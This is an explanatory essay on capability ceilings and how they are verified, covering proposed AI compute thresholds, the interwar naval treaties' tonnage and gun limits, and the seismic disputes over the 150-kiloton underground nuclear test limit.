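# Keeping a dangerous technology's capability at a fixed ceiling, and verifying that ceiling over time

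## What a capability ceiling is and what keeping one requires

A capability ceiling is a rule that permits a technology up to a stated level of performance and forbids anything above it. Governments have written such rules for the size of warships, the force of underground nuclear tests, the range of Iraq's missiles, the enrichment of Iran's uranium and the speed of exported computers. More recently, researchers have proposed ceilings for artificial intelligence, often on the amount of computation used to build a model, but none is in force as of December 2026.

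A capability ceiling lets people keep the useful part of a technology, but this also makes it harder to enforce than a total ban. Under a total ban, finding one forbidden object is enough to prove a violation. A ceiling allows the owner to keep the object, along with the factories and experts, so any dispute is about how powerful the object is.

### Ceilings and neighbouring kinds of rule

A capability ceiling allows activity up to a fixed level. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT, and both continued testing below that limit. A total ban has no permitted level. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, outlawed a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. A phase-out lowers the permitted level towards zero on a schedule, as the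 Montreal Protocol did for chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

A numerical limit restricts how many of a thing a party may have, but not how capable each one is. In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, for example, the United States and Russia agreed that each would have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a study for the US Congress, points out that the two sides never agreed on what counted as a deployed strategic warhead. Each declared its own total, and neither could confirm the other's.

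A freeze is a ceiling at whatever level exists on the day the rule begins. In their Interim Agreement on strategic weapons (*1972 SALT I*, 1972), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. They also limited submarine launchers to the number in service or under construction on the day of signature, apart from replacements for older ones. The agreement was both a freeze and a limit on numbers, so the categories overlap. Negotiators of a freeze do not have to agree on the right level, but the existing level was not chosen because it is safe, and freezing it preserves the lead of whoever is ahead.

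A ceiling can also move. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a limit on AI that the parties raise in steps as they meet agreed conditions. He found little precedent for written conditions of this kind. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole agreement would lapse; they mostly cover early withdrawal by individual states.

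### Why the limit usually falls on a proxy

Negotiators cannot directly measure how dangerous a warship or an AI model is, so they pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the dangerous capability, such as the ship's tonnage or the computation used to train the model. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper addressed to a major machine-learning conference, describes the trade-off in choosing a proxy for AI. Regulators can measure training computation reliably, but it may track risk poorly. Statistics on how people use a released model would track risk better but are hard to collect. Some researchers defend computation thresholds if regulators run them well, others reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to the harm.

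*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours limiting computation, as a proxy for capability, over testing models directly for dangerous abilities, mainly because such tests miss failures that nobody has thought of yet. A regulator can count computation without knowing in advance what the model will do. The white paper would still use tests to recalibrate the limit over time, which seems a sensible way to combine the two.

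A proxy can fail because the capability rises while the proxy stays the same, and the 1972 agreement is the standard example. Neither government would accept foreign inspectors on its soil, so the two had to limit something they could count by satellite, such as missile silos. Satellite images did not show how many warheads each missile carried. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the agreement did not cover warhead numbers or bombers, so both sides could fit several independently aimed warheads to one missile. The number of launchers could stay fixed while the number of targets they could hit went up. Finke expects the same of a limit on training computation. He argues that even a limit below the amounts developers now commonly use would not pause AI, because better data and methods would keep improving the models trained within it.

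A proxy can also fail in the opposite way, by catching harmless activity. The risk is greatest for dual-use technologies, which have both permitted civil uses and dangerous ones. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which may hold beer, vaccines or biological agents. The article draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civil one and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to identify as military and have little connection to ordinary industry, whereas military biotechnology is hard to tell from civil biotechnology and the technology is deeply integrated into industry. Large AI data centres fall somewhere between. Their size and power use make them hard to hide, but the same machines may serve a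 commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day.

Fixing one failure tends to worsen the other. If a regulator lowers a limit to keep pace with improving methods, more ordinary work exceeds it.

### Monitoring and verification

In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft distinguishes monitoring from verification, though people often use "verification" for both. Monitoring is gathering data that bear on an obligation, and verification is political leaders' judgement of whether a party is meeting it. Under the American-Soviet treaties, inspectors only monitored. They could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a finding might depend on information from other sources that they had never seen.

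Woolf breaks the process into five parts. The treaty text defines what is allowed, monitoring collects data, analysts interpret the data, political leaders evaluate the analysis, and someone resolves any issues they find. Much of the data in nuclear arms control came from national technical means, which are a state's own instruments for watching others from outside their territory, such as satellites and radars. States would run these even without a treaty, whereas inspections on the other side's territory happen only because a treaty provides for them.

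Whether a treaty is verifiable is a political judgement. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, argued in a 1988 study of nuclear test limits that nobody can call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable without first judging how much undetected cheating would matter. Every monitoring system leaves some uncertainty. Whether that uncertainty is tolerable depends on what a cheat could gain from it, how likely cheating is, and what the treaty is worth to the party doing the checking.

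The study's illustration is a treaty that keeps each of two countries to its own side of a frozen river. Thin ice stands for good monitoring, deep water for the consequences of getting caught, and the far bank for the advantage that a violation would bring. Fairly solid ice is enough to deter crossing if the water is deep and the far bank holds nothing worth having, but the ice must be very thin if the water is shallow and the far bank holds a great prize. An engineer can measure the ice, but a government can only guess how much the other side wants to cross, and a nervous government that guesses badly will demand more monitoring than deterrence needs.

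In test ban talks in early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept, and as War on the Rocks observes, neither number came from a seismologist. The American standard for verification also shifted with the political climate. In the 1970s officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would catch lesser violations too, though Woolf finds that the two standards looked much alike once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate. By 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed verification measures in the Moscow Treaty, since in his view neither side had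 any interest in evading it.

The instruments still matter, because without decent monitoring there is nothing to judge. But better instruments also carry a risk, since the access that proves compliance can reveal weaknesses that a rival might exploit in a war. A state may therefore refuse inspection even when it has nothing illegal to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this risk to explain why arms control is so rare.

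### Breakout time and the response window

Detecting a violation is of little use if no response follows. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. Deterrence depends on the reaction, which includes world opinion, the injured country's political response, and above all the military steps that country takes to restore its position or go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, treats how to respond to a detected violation as the fundamental question of compliance. During the Cold War, many American analysts believed that Washington would detect Soviet violations but lack the means or the will to respond.

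Breakout time is the time a party would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one if it stopped complying. The term is familiar from the 2015 agreement that capped Iran's uranium enrichment. The response window is the time the other parties have to detect a violation and act before it becomes decisive. If reaching the dangerous level is itself decisive, the response window equals the breakout time.

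Suppose a country would need twelve months to break out. Its rivals would notice a secret programme after four months and need another five to agree on what they had seen and respond effectively. They would finish in month nine, three months before the breakout, so the country would have little reason to try. If the technology then improves until a breakout takes only eight months, the same response would come a month too late, even though the monitoring is as good as before and everyone has kept the rules.

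Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes this condition for a pause in AI development. If D is the delay before detection, ℓ the delay before the response takes effect and T the time a secret programme needs to catch up with the paused leader, then the leader keeps its lead only if

D + ℓ < T.

The exception is when the agreed pause would end before the response was ready. The leader then restarts on schedule, so the months left in the pause replace D + ℓ. Satisfying the inequality is only a minimum requirement, and Iklé's point still applies if a government detects the violation in time but does nothing.

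### The same ideas applied to AI

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust by working through data. This adjustment is called training, and running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Both use compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity needed for the calculations. A training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, whereas FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. Many proposals put the ceiling on training because a few enormous facilities are much easier to watch than every small cluster that could run a copy.

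Training compute, though, is an unusually unreliable proxy for capability. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, and the estimates Barnett collects put the yearly reduction anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold. If a model needs ten times the permitted compute today, developers could train an equally capable one within the same limit in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. Capability also grows after training. Developers can let a model reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times, or connect it to tools and memory. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds governments have written so far do not address any of these methods.

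### Questions to ask of any ceiling

The same questions apply to a battleship and to an AI model:

- What did the rule cap, and how closely did that track the danger?
- At what level, and why there? Negotiators may choose a level because something dangerous begins just above it, because their instruments cannot see below it, or because it suits what they already own.
- What did anyone actually measure?
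- Who did the measuring: rivals watching from outside, an international inspectorate, or the party under the limit?
- What went on improving underneath, and did it shorten the breakout time?
- How did the ceiling end, if it has ended? A rule that expires on schedule is a different case from one that a party secretly broke, openly abandoned or simply outgrew.

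## Battleship size and gun calibre, 1922–1936

In 1921 the three largest navies were entering a battleship race that none of them wanted to pay for. The US Congress had approved the biggest naval programme in American history, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Japan's naval budget grew nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022). Britain had just fought a ruinous war. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers stop building, scrap ships he listed by name and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy kept most of his plan in the Washington Naval Treaty, which they signed on 6 February 1922.

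### What the treaty limited

The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited each warship's weight and the calibre, or bore diameter, of its largest gun. It also limited each country's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers.

| | Largest ship | Largest gun | Total: US and Britain, each | Total: Japan | Total: France and Italy, each |
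|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 175,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for two ships | 8 inches | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Cruisers and all other warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | none | none | none |

No party could begin a new capital ship until November 1931, except for two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. After that, a navy could replace a ship only when it was twenty years old. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old battleship, but most could not thicken its side armour or fit bigger guns. The parties also agreed not to build oversized warships for other countries.

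The 35,000-ton limit was just above the largest battleships that the American and Japanese navies were keeping, the *Maryland* at 32,600 tons and the *Mutsu* at 33,800. It did not mark a size at which battleships became dangerous. Britain kept the 41,200-ton *Hood* as an exception. The national totals came from what the Americans called the "stop now" plan, which halted construction at about half the level that the US Navy's planning board had wanted, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. The treaty was therefore close to a freeze, and Japan accepted its smaller share only in return for a ban on new American and British fortifications across much of the Pacific.

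The cruiser limit had a similar origin. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the others would accept, so the negotiators gave up on capping the total and set limits only for individual ships. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, traces those limits to the *Hawkins* class, which Britain already had.

### Agreeing on what a ship weighs

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so depends heavily on what is aboard. The American cruiser *Pensacola* displaced 9,097 tons by the treaty's measure and 11,512 tons loaded, according to History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers*. Before 1922 each navy had its own convention for measuring displacement, so a limit of 10,000 tons would have meant something different in each country.

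The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a complete ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition, food and drinking water for war, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Because fuel was left out, a navy with an ocean to cross did not have to give up armour or guns to carry the fuel it needed.

The definition still left room for interpretation, because navies could differ over how much ammunition a ship carries in war. In Hansard (1931), the record of the British Parliament, the Admiralty admitted that it did not know whether other navies counted the same number of rounds per gun or the same weight of shell. Outsiders also could not measure standard displacement directly, because it describes a ship with full magazines and empty fuel tanks, and ships hardly ever sail in that condition. Wellman's *Warship Displacement* explains that calculating a ship's true weight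 requires knowing the shape of its hull. Where navies kept that shape secret, reference books printed the figure that the owner announced, which in some cases was false.

### Checking without inspectors

Each government had to tell the others when it authorised, began and completed a replacement capital ship or carrier, and to give the ship's standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (depth in the water). Nobody had the right to go aboard and check. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar agreements, found no sign that the negotiators had considered an inspectorate. The navies apparently relied on their attachés, the officers posted to embassies, and seldom complained about what they got. American attachés in Tokyo around the time of the conference worked largely from open sources, according to Munson, a US naval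 officer.

This was probably good enough for counting battleships. The treaty allowed a country to start building a replacement three years before the old ship was due to be retired, which suggests roughly how long construction took. A forbidden battleship would have been in a shipyard for years, so rivals who noticed it late could still have started their own.

Weight was much harder to check. Japan declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers of the 1930s at 8,500 tons. The design had reached 9,500 tons by 1931, according to the warship reference site Navypedia, and the finished ships displaced 11,169 tons on trials. Japan gained from the low figure because a second treaty, signed in 1930, limited each country's total cruiser tonnage. When British naval intelligence passed on the official tonnage in 1935, the Royal Navy's chief designer replied that the Japanese must be building their ships out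 of cardboard or lying.

American intelligence was still unsure seven years later. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition sheet, lists 8,500 tons as official and 14,000 as an estimate, for ships that by then carried heavier guns. It also gives a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A slender cruiser hull fills a little over half of the box formed by its length, beam and draught, so the sheet's dimensions give roughly 8,500 tons, consistent with the official weight. An observer on the quay can estimate a ship's length and beam, but cannot see how deep the ship would float with its fuel tanks empty.

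Italy exceeded the 10,000-ton limit too. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* lists the ship's standard displacement as 11,683 tons, about 17 per cent over.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 1968 study's judgement that the signatories appear to have honoured the naval treaties. The study also found no meaningful relationship between the amount of supervision in a treaty and how well countries complied. The Treaty of Versailles gave the Allies inspectors in Germany, yet it was violated many more times than the naval treaties. The study attributes this to the victors having imposed Versailles, whereas the naval powers negotiated their own limits. That is plausible, but inspectors also find violations that would otherwise stay hidden, so compliance with a treaty that lacks them will look better than it is.

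The lack of access also led to false suspicions. American officers feared that Japan was fortifying its Pacific islands, which no naval observer could visit, and some officers who had once scorned inspection came to want it. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study reports that Japanese records did not support the fear.

### Building up to the limit

With battleship construction suspended, the navies competed in cruisers, where the treaty limited the size of each ship but not the number. The maximum quickly became the normal size, much as chip designers later built processors just under American export limits. StMU Research Scholars, a student history site, says of the American ships that "The ceiling had become the floor." The *Pensacola* carried ten 8-inch guns at about 32 knots, but the armour on its gun houses was at most two and a half inches thick. Its designers had saved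 so much weight that the ship came out 900 tons below the limit, and they could have used those tons for protection.

Some officers doubted the need for such a ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argued that it was no better as a scout than a smaller cruiser with 6-inch guns, was worse at protecting the battle line from torpedo attack, and was mainly useful for hunting other cruisers. On this view, the treaty's "arbitrary characteristics" had created a new type of warship.

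Japan's designers went further to save weight. They welded the *Mogami* hulls to lighten them and planned the gun turrets so that the navy could quickly replace the 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch ones. The ships were top-heavy, and gunnery trials cracked the welds. The repairs added bulges to the hulls and slowed the ships by two knots.

Navies also shifted effort to other weapons. The 1922 treaty did not limit the number of submarines, because France and others resisted British attempts to ban them. It capped carriers but classed the existing ones as experimental, so navies could replace them at any age. It also let each party convert two capital ships from the scrap list into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. In 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended longer-range submarines, more carrier aviation, modernised battleships and 10,000-ton cruisers to make up for the bases the treaty ruled out. The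 tonnage limits tracked naval power reasonably well in 1921, when most admirals still measured it in battleships, but they barely accounted for aircraft.

### The London treaties and Japan's withdrawal

A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the smaller ships, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and closed a gap in the carrier rules. The 1922 definition had covered only carriers above 10,000 tons, so the new treaty set a gun limit of 6.1 inches for smaller ones, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.

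France and Italy stayed outside the new totals, so a country could keep to its limit while an outsider built past it. Article 21, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, let a party raise its own tonnage if it judged an outsider's new ships to be a material threat to its security. The party had to tell the others how much it would add and why, but it did not need their consent, and they could then make proportionate increases. This became known as the escalator clause. The three governments applied it in 1936 to keep tonnage, as shown by the correspondence in the U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States*.

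The 1930 treaty gave Japan almost 70 per cent of the American tonnage in the smaller classes, but only a little over 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, where Japanese admirals had also demanded 70 per cent. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, describes the fight that followed in Tokyo. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the Emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later an attacker shot him, and he died after months of illness. Opponents of the treaty then drove its supporters out of influential posts in the navy. By this time much of the Japanese public saw the ratio itself as an insulting statement of Western superiority.

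In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. One party's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so the limits would lapse on 31 December 1936. Japan offered to stay only if all three navies had the same upper limit, and its delegates walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936.

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships but lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, which would return to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not joined by April 1937. It also limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons. The parties agreed to exchange their building programmes every year and to send each other the details of each ship at least four months before construction began. These rules required more disclosure than the 1922 treaty, but they did not apply to Japan, the country that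 most worried the signatories.

The automatic increase applied only to guns, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. Raising the weight limit took further negotiation, and on 30 June 1938 the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938) records the British government telling Parliament that this was more than it had wanted, but the lowest figure the parties could agree on. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 tons for the present, and in September 1939 it formally withdrew from what remained of the naval treaties.

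### Whether the treaties prevented a race

Between the signing of the Washington treaty and the end of 1936, the three largest navies began no battleships except the two Britain was permitted. The naval race of 1921 stopped, but historians disagree about how much credit the treaties deserve and who was left worse off by them.

Winston Churchill thought in 1927 that the real limits on navies were reason and each country's finances, and that treaties were a convenience. The timing gives him some support, since governments accepted limits while they believed that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, and lost interest in the 1930s when warship orders seemed to help their economies. But a government that wants to save money may still keep building if it thinks its rivals will. The treaties gave each government some assurance that the others would stop too, and the scrapping of ships went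 ahead on schedule.

The main criticism of the naval treaties is that they left the United States unprepared for war with Japan. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, believed that the navy would have been readier without any of them. Yet the American fleet was below its treaty limits for years, so the limits alone cannot explain why it was small. In the 1920s Congress authorised eight large cruisers but at first funded only two. Even after Japan gave notice of withdrawal, the United States "reacted sluggishly", according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The treaties may have done harm indirectly, because enthusiasm for disarmament made it easier for American leaders to ignore the shortfall. The ban on Pacific fortifications was a more direct handicap, but it restricted bases rather than the size of ships.

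Cheating mattered less than critics suggest. An extra thousand tons or so helped a cruiser but did not change the balance between fleets. Naval Gazing (2019) accepts that cheating was extensive and still defends the treaties. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, John Jordan's history of 1920s warship design also finds that the treaties were not disastrous for any signatory.

According to Dingman, present-day historians broadly agree that the treaties saved money and eased relations for a time, but did not end the professional rivalry between navies. The treaties affected the fleets unevenly. American officers, short of bases and money, rethought their carriers and submarines and fought better as a result. Japan, free of the treaty limits after 1936, built the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships in the world. Dingman considers them a waste of money that distracted the navy from intelligence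 and anti-submarine defence, which might have saved its merchant fleet.

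## The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both kept testing underground, with no limit on size until the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It capped each underground weapon test at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Like the cruiser rules of 1922, it limited size but not number. The size of a test was harder to check than that of a cruiser, which a naval attaché could look at, because foreign governments had to judge it mainly from the tremor the test caused. The two governments spent much of the next sixteen years arguing about how to read those tremors.

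### How the limit came to be 150

Nixon and Brezhnev had hoped for a deal on strategic weapons that summer, but neither could get his own government to agree on terms. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says that they could finish a test limit in time to make the summit look like a success. The two delegations wrote the text in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank.

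Fred Iklé, who had earlier asked what should follow the detection of a violation, now directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and Kissinger raised the American offer before the Soviets had answered the first one.

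Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, gives a version in which the number came down, with the US military wanting 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreeing on 200, and Nixon then holding out for 150. Timerbaev negotiated for the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but he missed the final meeting and heard this story ten years later from an American official. The American record, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, fits the first version better. In it, Kissinger reports that the United States has already proposed 150, and Nixon does not press for anything lower. Brezhnev, who says he would rather end all tests, accepts the figure as "a big concession on our part". However, the record contains none of the earlier figures, so it cannot settle which version is right.

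Neither account attributes the choice of 150 kilotons to what instruments could detect. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was most likely chosen because it interfered least with American weapons work, and US government papers support their view. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) asked for room to modernise American nuclear forces. Lodal and Sonnefeldt's memo to Kissinger, *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, addressed his questions about the ban's effect on the warhead for the Trident missile.

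The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage in conducting very large tests. Very large tests in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas, and the American alternative, an island off Alaska, had political and environmental problems. The Soviet Union had the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where American experts thought it had tested up to about 3,000 kilotons underground.

### The delay, the "whoops" clause and peaceful explosions

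The limit did not apply until 31 March 1976. The delay gave negotiators time to write a companion treaty on peaceful explosions and gave weapons designers time to finish their large tests. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, relayed Nixon's condition that no limit start before January 1976 and his order for a plan to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by then.

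A burst of large tests followed. The American tests included prototypes with two to seven times the permitted explosive yield. The director of Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, later testified that these tests had supplied the data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads and the B83 bomb. American officials assumed that the Soviets had done the same. For a few years, tests slightly over the limit seemed less important because each side believed that the other already had what it needed for its next generation of weapons.

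Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments also agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. This became known as the "whoops" clause.

Peaceful nuclear explosions were a bigger gap. The Soviet Union set off 124 between 1965 and 1988, for purposes such as storing gas underground and experiments in digging canals. The United States tried 27 and then lost interest. A nuclear device for digging a canal is essentially the same as a bomb, so without a matching limit on peaceful explosions, either country could have tested a weapon above 150 kilotons and claimed it was for civil engineering.

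The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed in May 1976 after a year and a half of talks, applied the same 150-kiloton limit to single explosions. It allowed groups of charges totaling up to 1,500 kilotons. When a group's total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other side could send observers to check that no single charge exceeded the limit. The observers had no right to see the devices.

The two treaties distinguished weapon tests from peaceful explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared test site counted as a weapon test, and peaceful ones had to take place elsewhere. Timerbaev concedes that a country could still have disguised a weapon test as a peaceful explosion.

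### Estimating a yield from far away

Seismometers all over the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but it was difficult to tell from their readings whether a test was 150 kilotons or 250.

Seismologists begin with the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth and usually arrives first. They measure its largest swing in the first few seconds, divide by the duration of one cycle, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. They then convert magnitude into yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

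magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

The yield is in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The United States kept its values of A and B secret. It had derived them from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large Nevada explosions that is equivalent to setting A to 3.96 and B to 0.8. By that formula, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.7.

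The site correction caused most of the trouble. The upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust, is unusually hot under Nevada, and hot rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. An explosion of the same yield therefore produces a larger signal from Kazakhstan than from Nevada, and applying the Nevada formula without a correction overestimates the yield of Soviet tests.

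The United States had already seen this happen with a test of its own. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island where P waves also lose little strength. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) puts B at about 0.75 for hard-rock explosions above one kiloton, which makes the error in magnitude

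0.75 × log(300 ÷ 80) = 0.43

With Evernden and Marsh's slope of 0.8, it would be 0.46. Because the scale is logarithmic, either figure was enough to multiply the estimated yield by 3.75.

A limit on magnitude would have been much easier to check than a limit on yield, since any country with seismometers can measure magnitude. But it would have allowed the United States much larger tests than the Soviet Union. In June 1974 the Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission suggested a threshold of magnitude 5.8, which by the published formulas corresponds to about 200 kilotons in Nevada and about 60 in eastern Kazakhstan.

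According to Evernden and Marsh, studies within the US Defense Department had demonstrated the difference between the sites by the early 1970s. The government accepted it only in 1977, and then applied a correction of 0.2. Its scientific advisers had recommended about half of what the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure they did not underestimate a Soviet test.

Other evidence pointed to a correction of 0.35 to 0.45. Surface waves travel through the crust and largely bypass the hot mantle, so seismologists can compare them with P waves to find how much strength the P waves have lost. *Estimating the Yields of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study, reports an offset of 0.3 to 0.4 by this method. P-wave travel times gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

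Evernden and Marsh also argue from the yields of Soviet missile warheads. American intelligence had used non-seismic evidence to estimate that the new warheads yielded 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large Soviet tests before 1976 were 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 lowered the estimates to between 400 and 500 kilotons, within the intelligence range.

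If the true difference was between 0.35 and 0.45, a correction of 0.2 would have made a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons appear to have a yield of roughly 230 to 310 kilotons.

### Random error and the charge of "likely" violations

Even with the right site correction, yield estimates vary. Officials usually described the American method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 out of 100 estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half would be above 150, so a country that tests right at the limit will seem to exceed it about half the time. The *Executive Summary* of the 1988 study counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200, whose estimates could come out above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit.

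Analysts can learn more from a series of tests than from any one of them. Suppose a country secretly tests ten times at 200 kilotons. If the errors are random and each yield estimate is accurate to within a factor of two, the average of the ten will almost always fall between about 160 and 250 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. But averaging does not remove an error in the correction for the test site's geology, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. The dispute over Soviet compliance was therefore largely about a few tenths of a magnitude unit in that correction.

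At first the two governments kept their complaints private. Timerbaev had a 1985 list of 13 American inquiries about possible Soviet overruns and 8 Soviet inquiries about American ones. The Reagan administration made the accusation public, reporting to Congress that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation" of the treaty. In 1982 it declined to resume talks on a total test ban, partly because it suspected such violations, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, treated the violations as fact.

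The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk rose from magnitude 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 within a few years, which gave some reason to suspect violations. If the earlier tests had been at 150 kilotons, the later ones were far above it. With a correction of 0.45, however, the rise is from about 55 kilotons to about 170. OTA notes that the Soviets may have moved their larger tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya, which would explain the rise without a violation.

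That still leaves a figure of 170 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh estimated that the five largest Semipalatinsk tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They expected some remaining detail of the seismology to explain the excess over the limit, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, which OTA reproduced, give an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests.

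OTA concluded that every estimated Soviet yield fell within the 90 per cent confidence range for tests of 150 kilotons or less. Livermore, which designed American warheads, also found in its own statistical studies that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit. Because the range is wide, these findings cannot rule out an occasional small overrun, but they gave the government little basis for calling violations likely. When Congress asked the head of the arms control agency in 1988 to explain the charge, he replied in effect that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote only that past evidence suggested overruns.

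### The case for measuring on site

The Reagan administration argued that a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates was too large. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on test limits, told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have reached 300. Most Soviet intercontinental missile warheads by then had yields of around 500 kilotons, so occasional tests at 300 to 450 kilotons could have real military value.

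Barker's figures made the problem sound worse than it was. As van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and an equal chance of being measured above 600.

The administration had a better argument about the lack of data. The 1974 protocol provided for an exchange of geological information and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, but only upon ratification. It gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported. Without a Soviet explosion of independently confirmed yield, American seismologists had to estimate the site correction indirectly.

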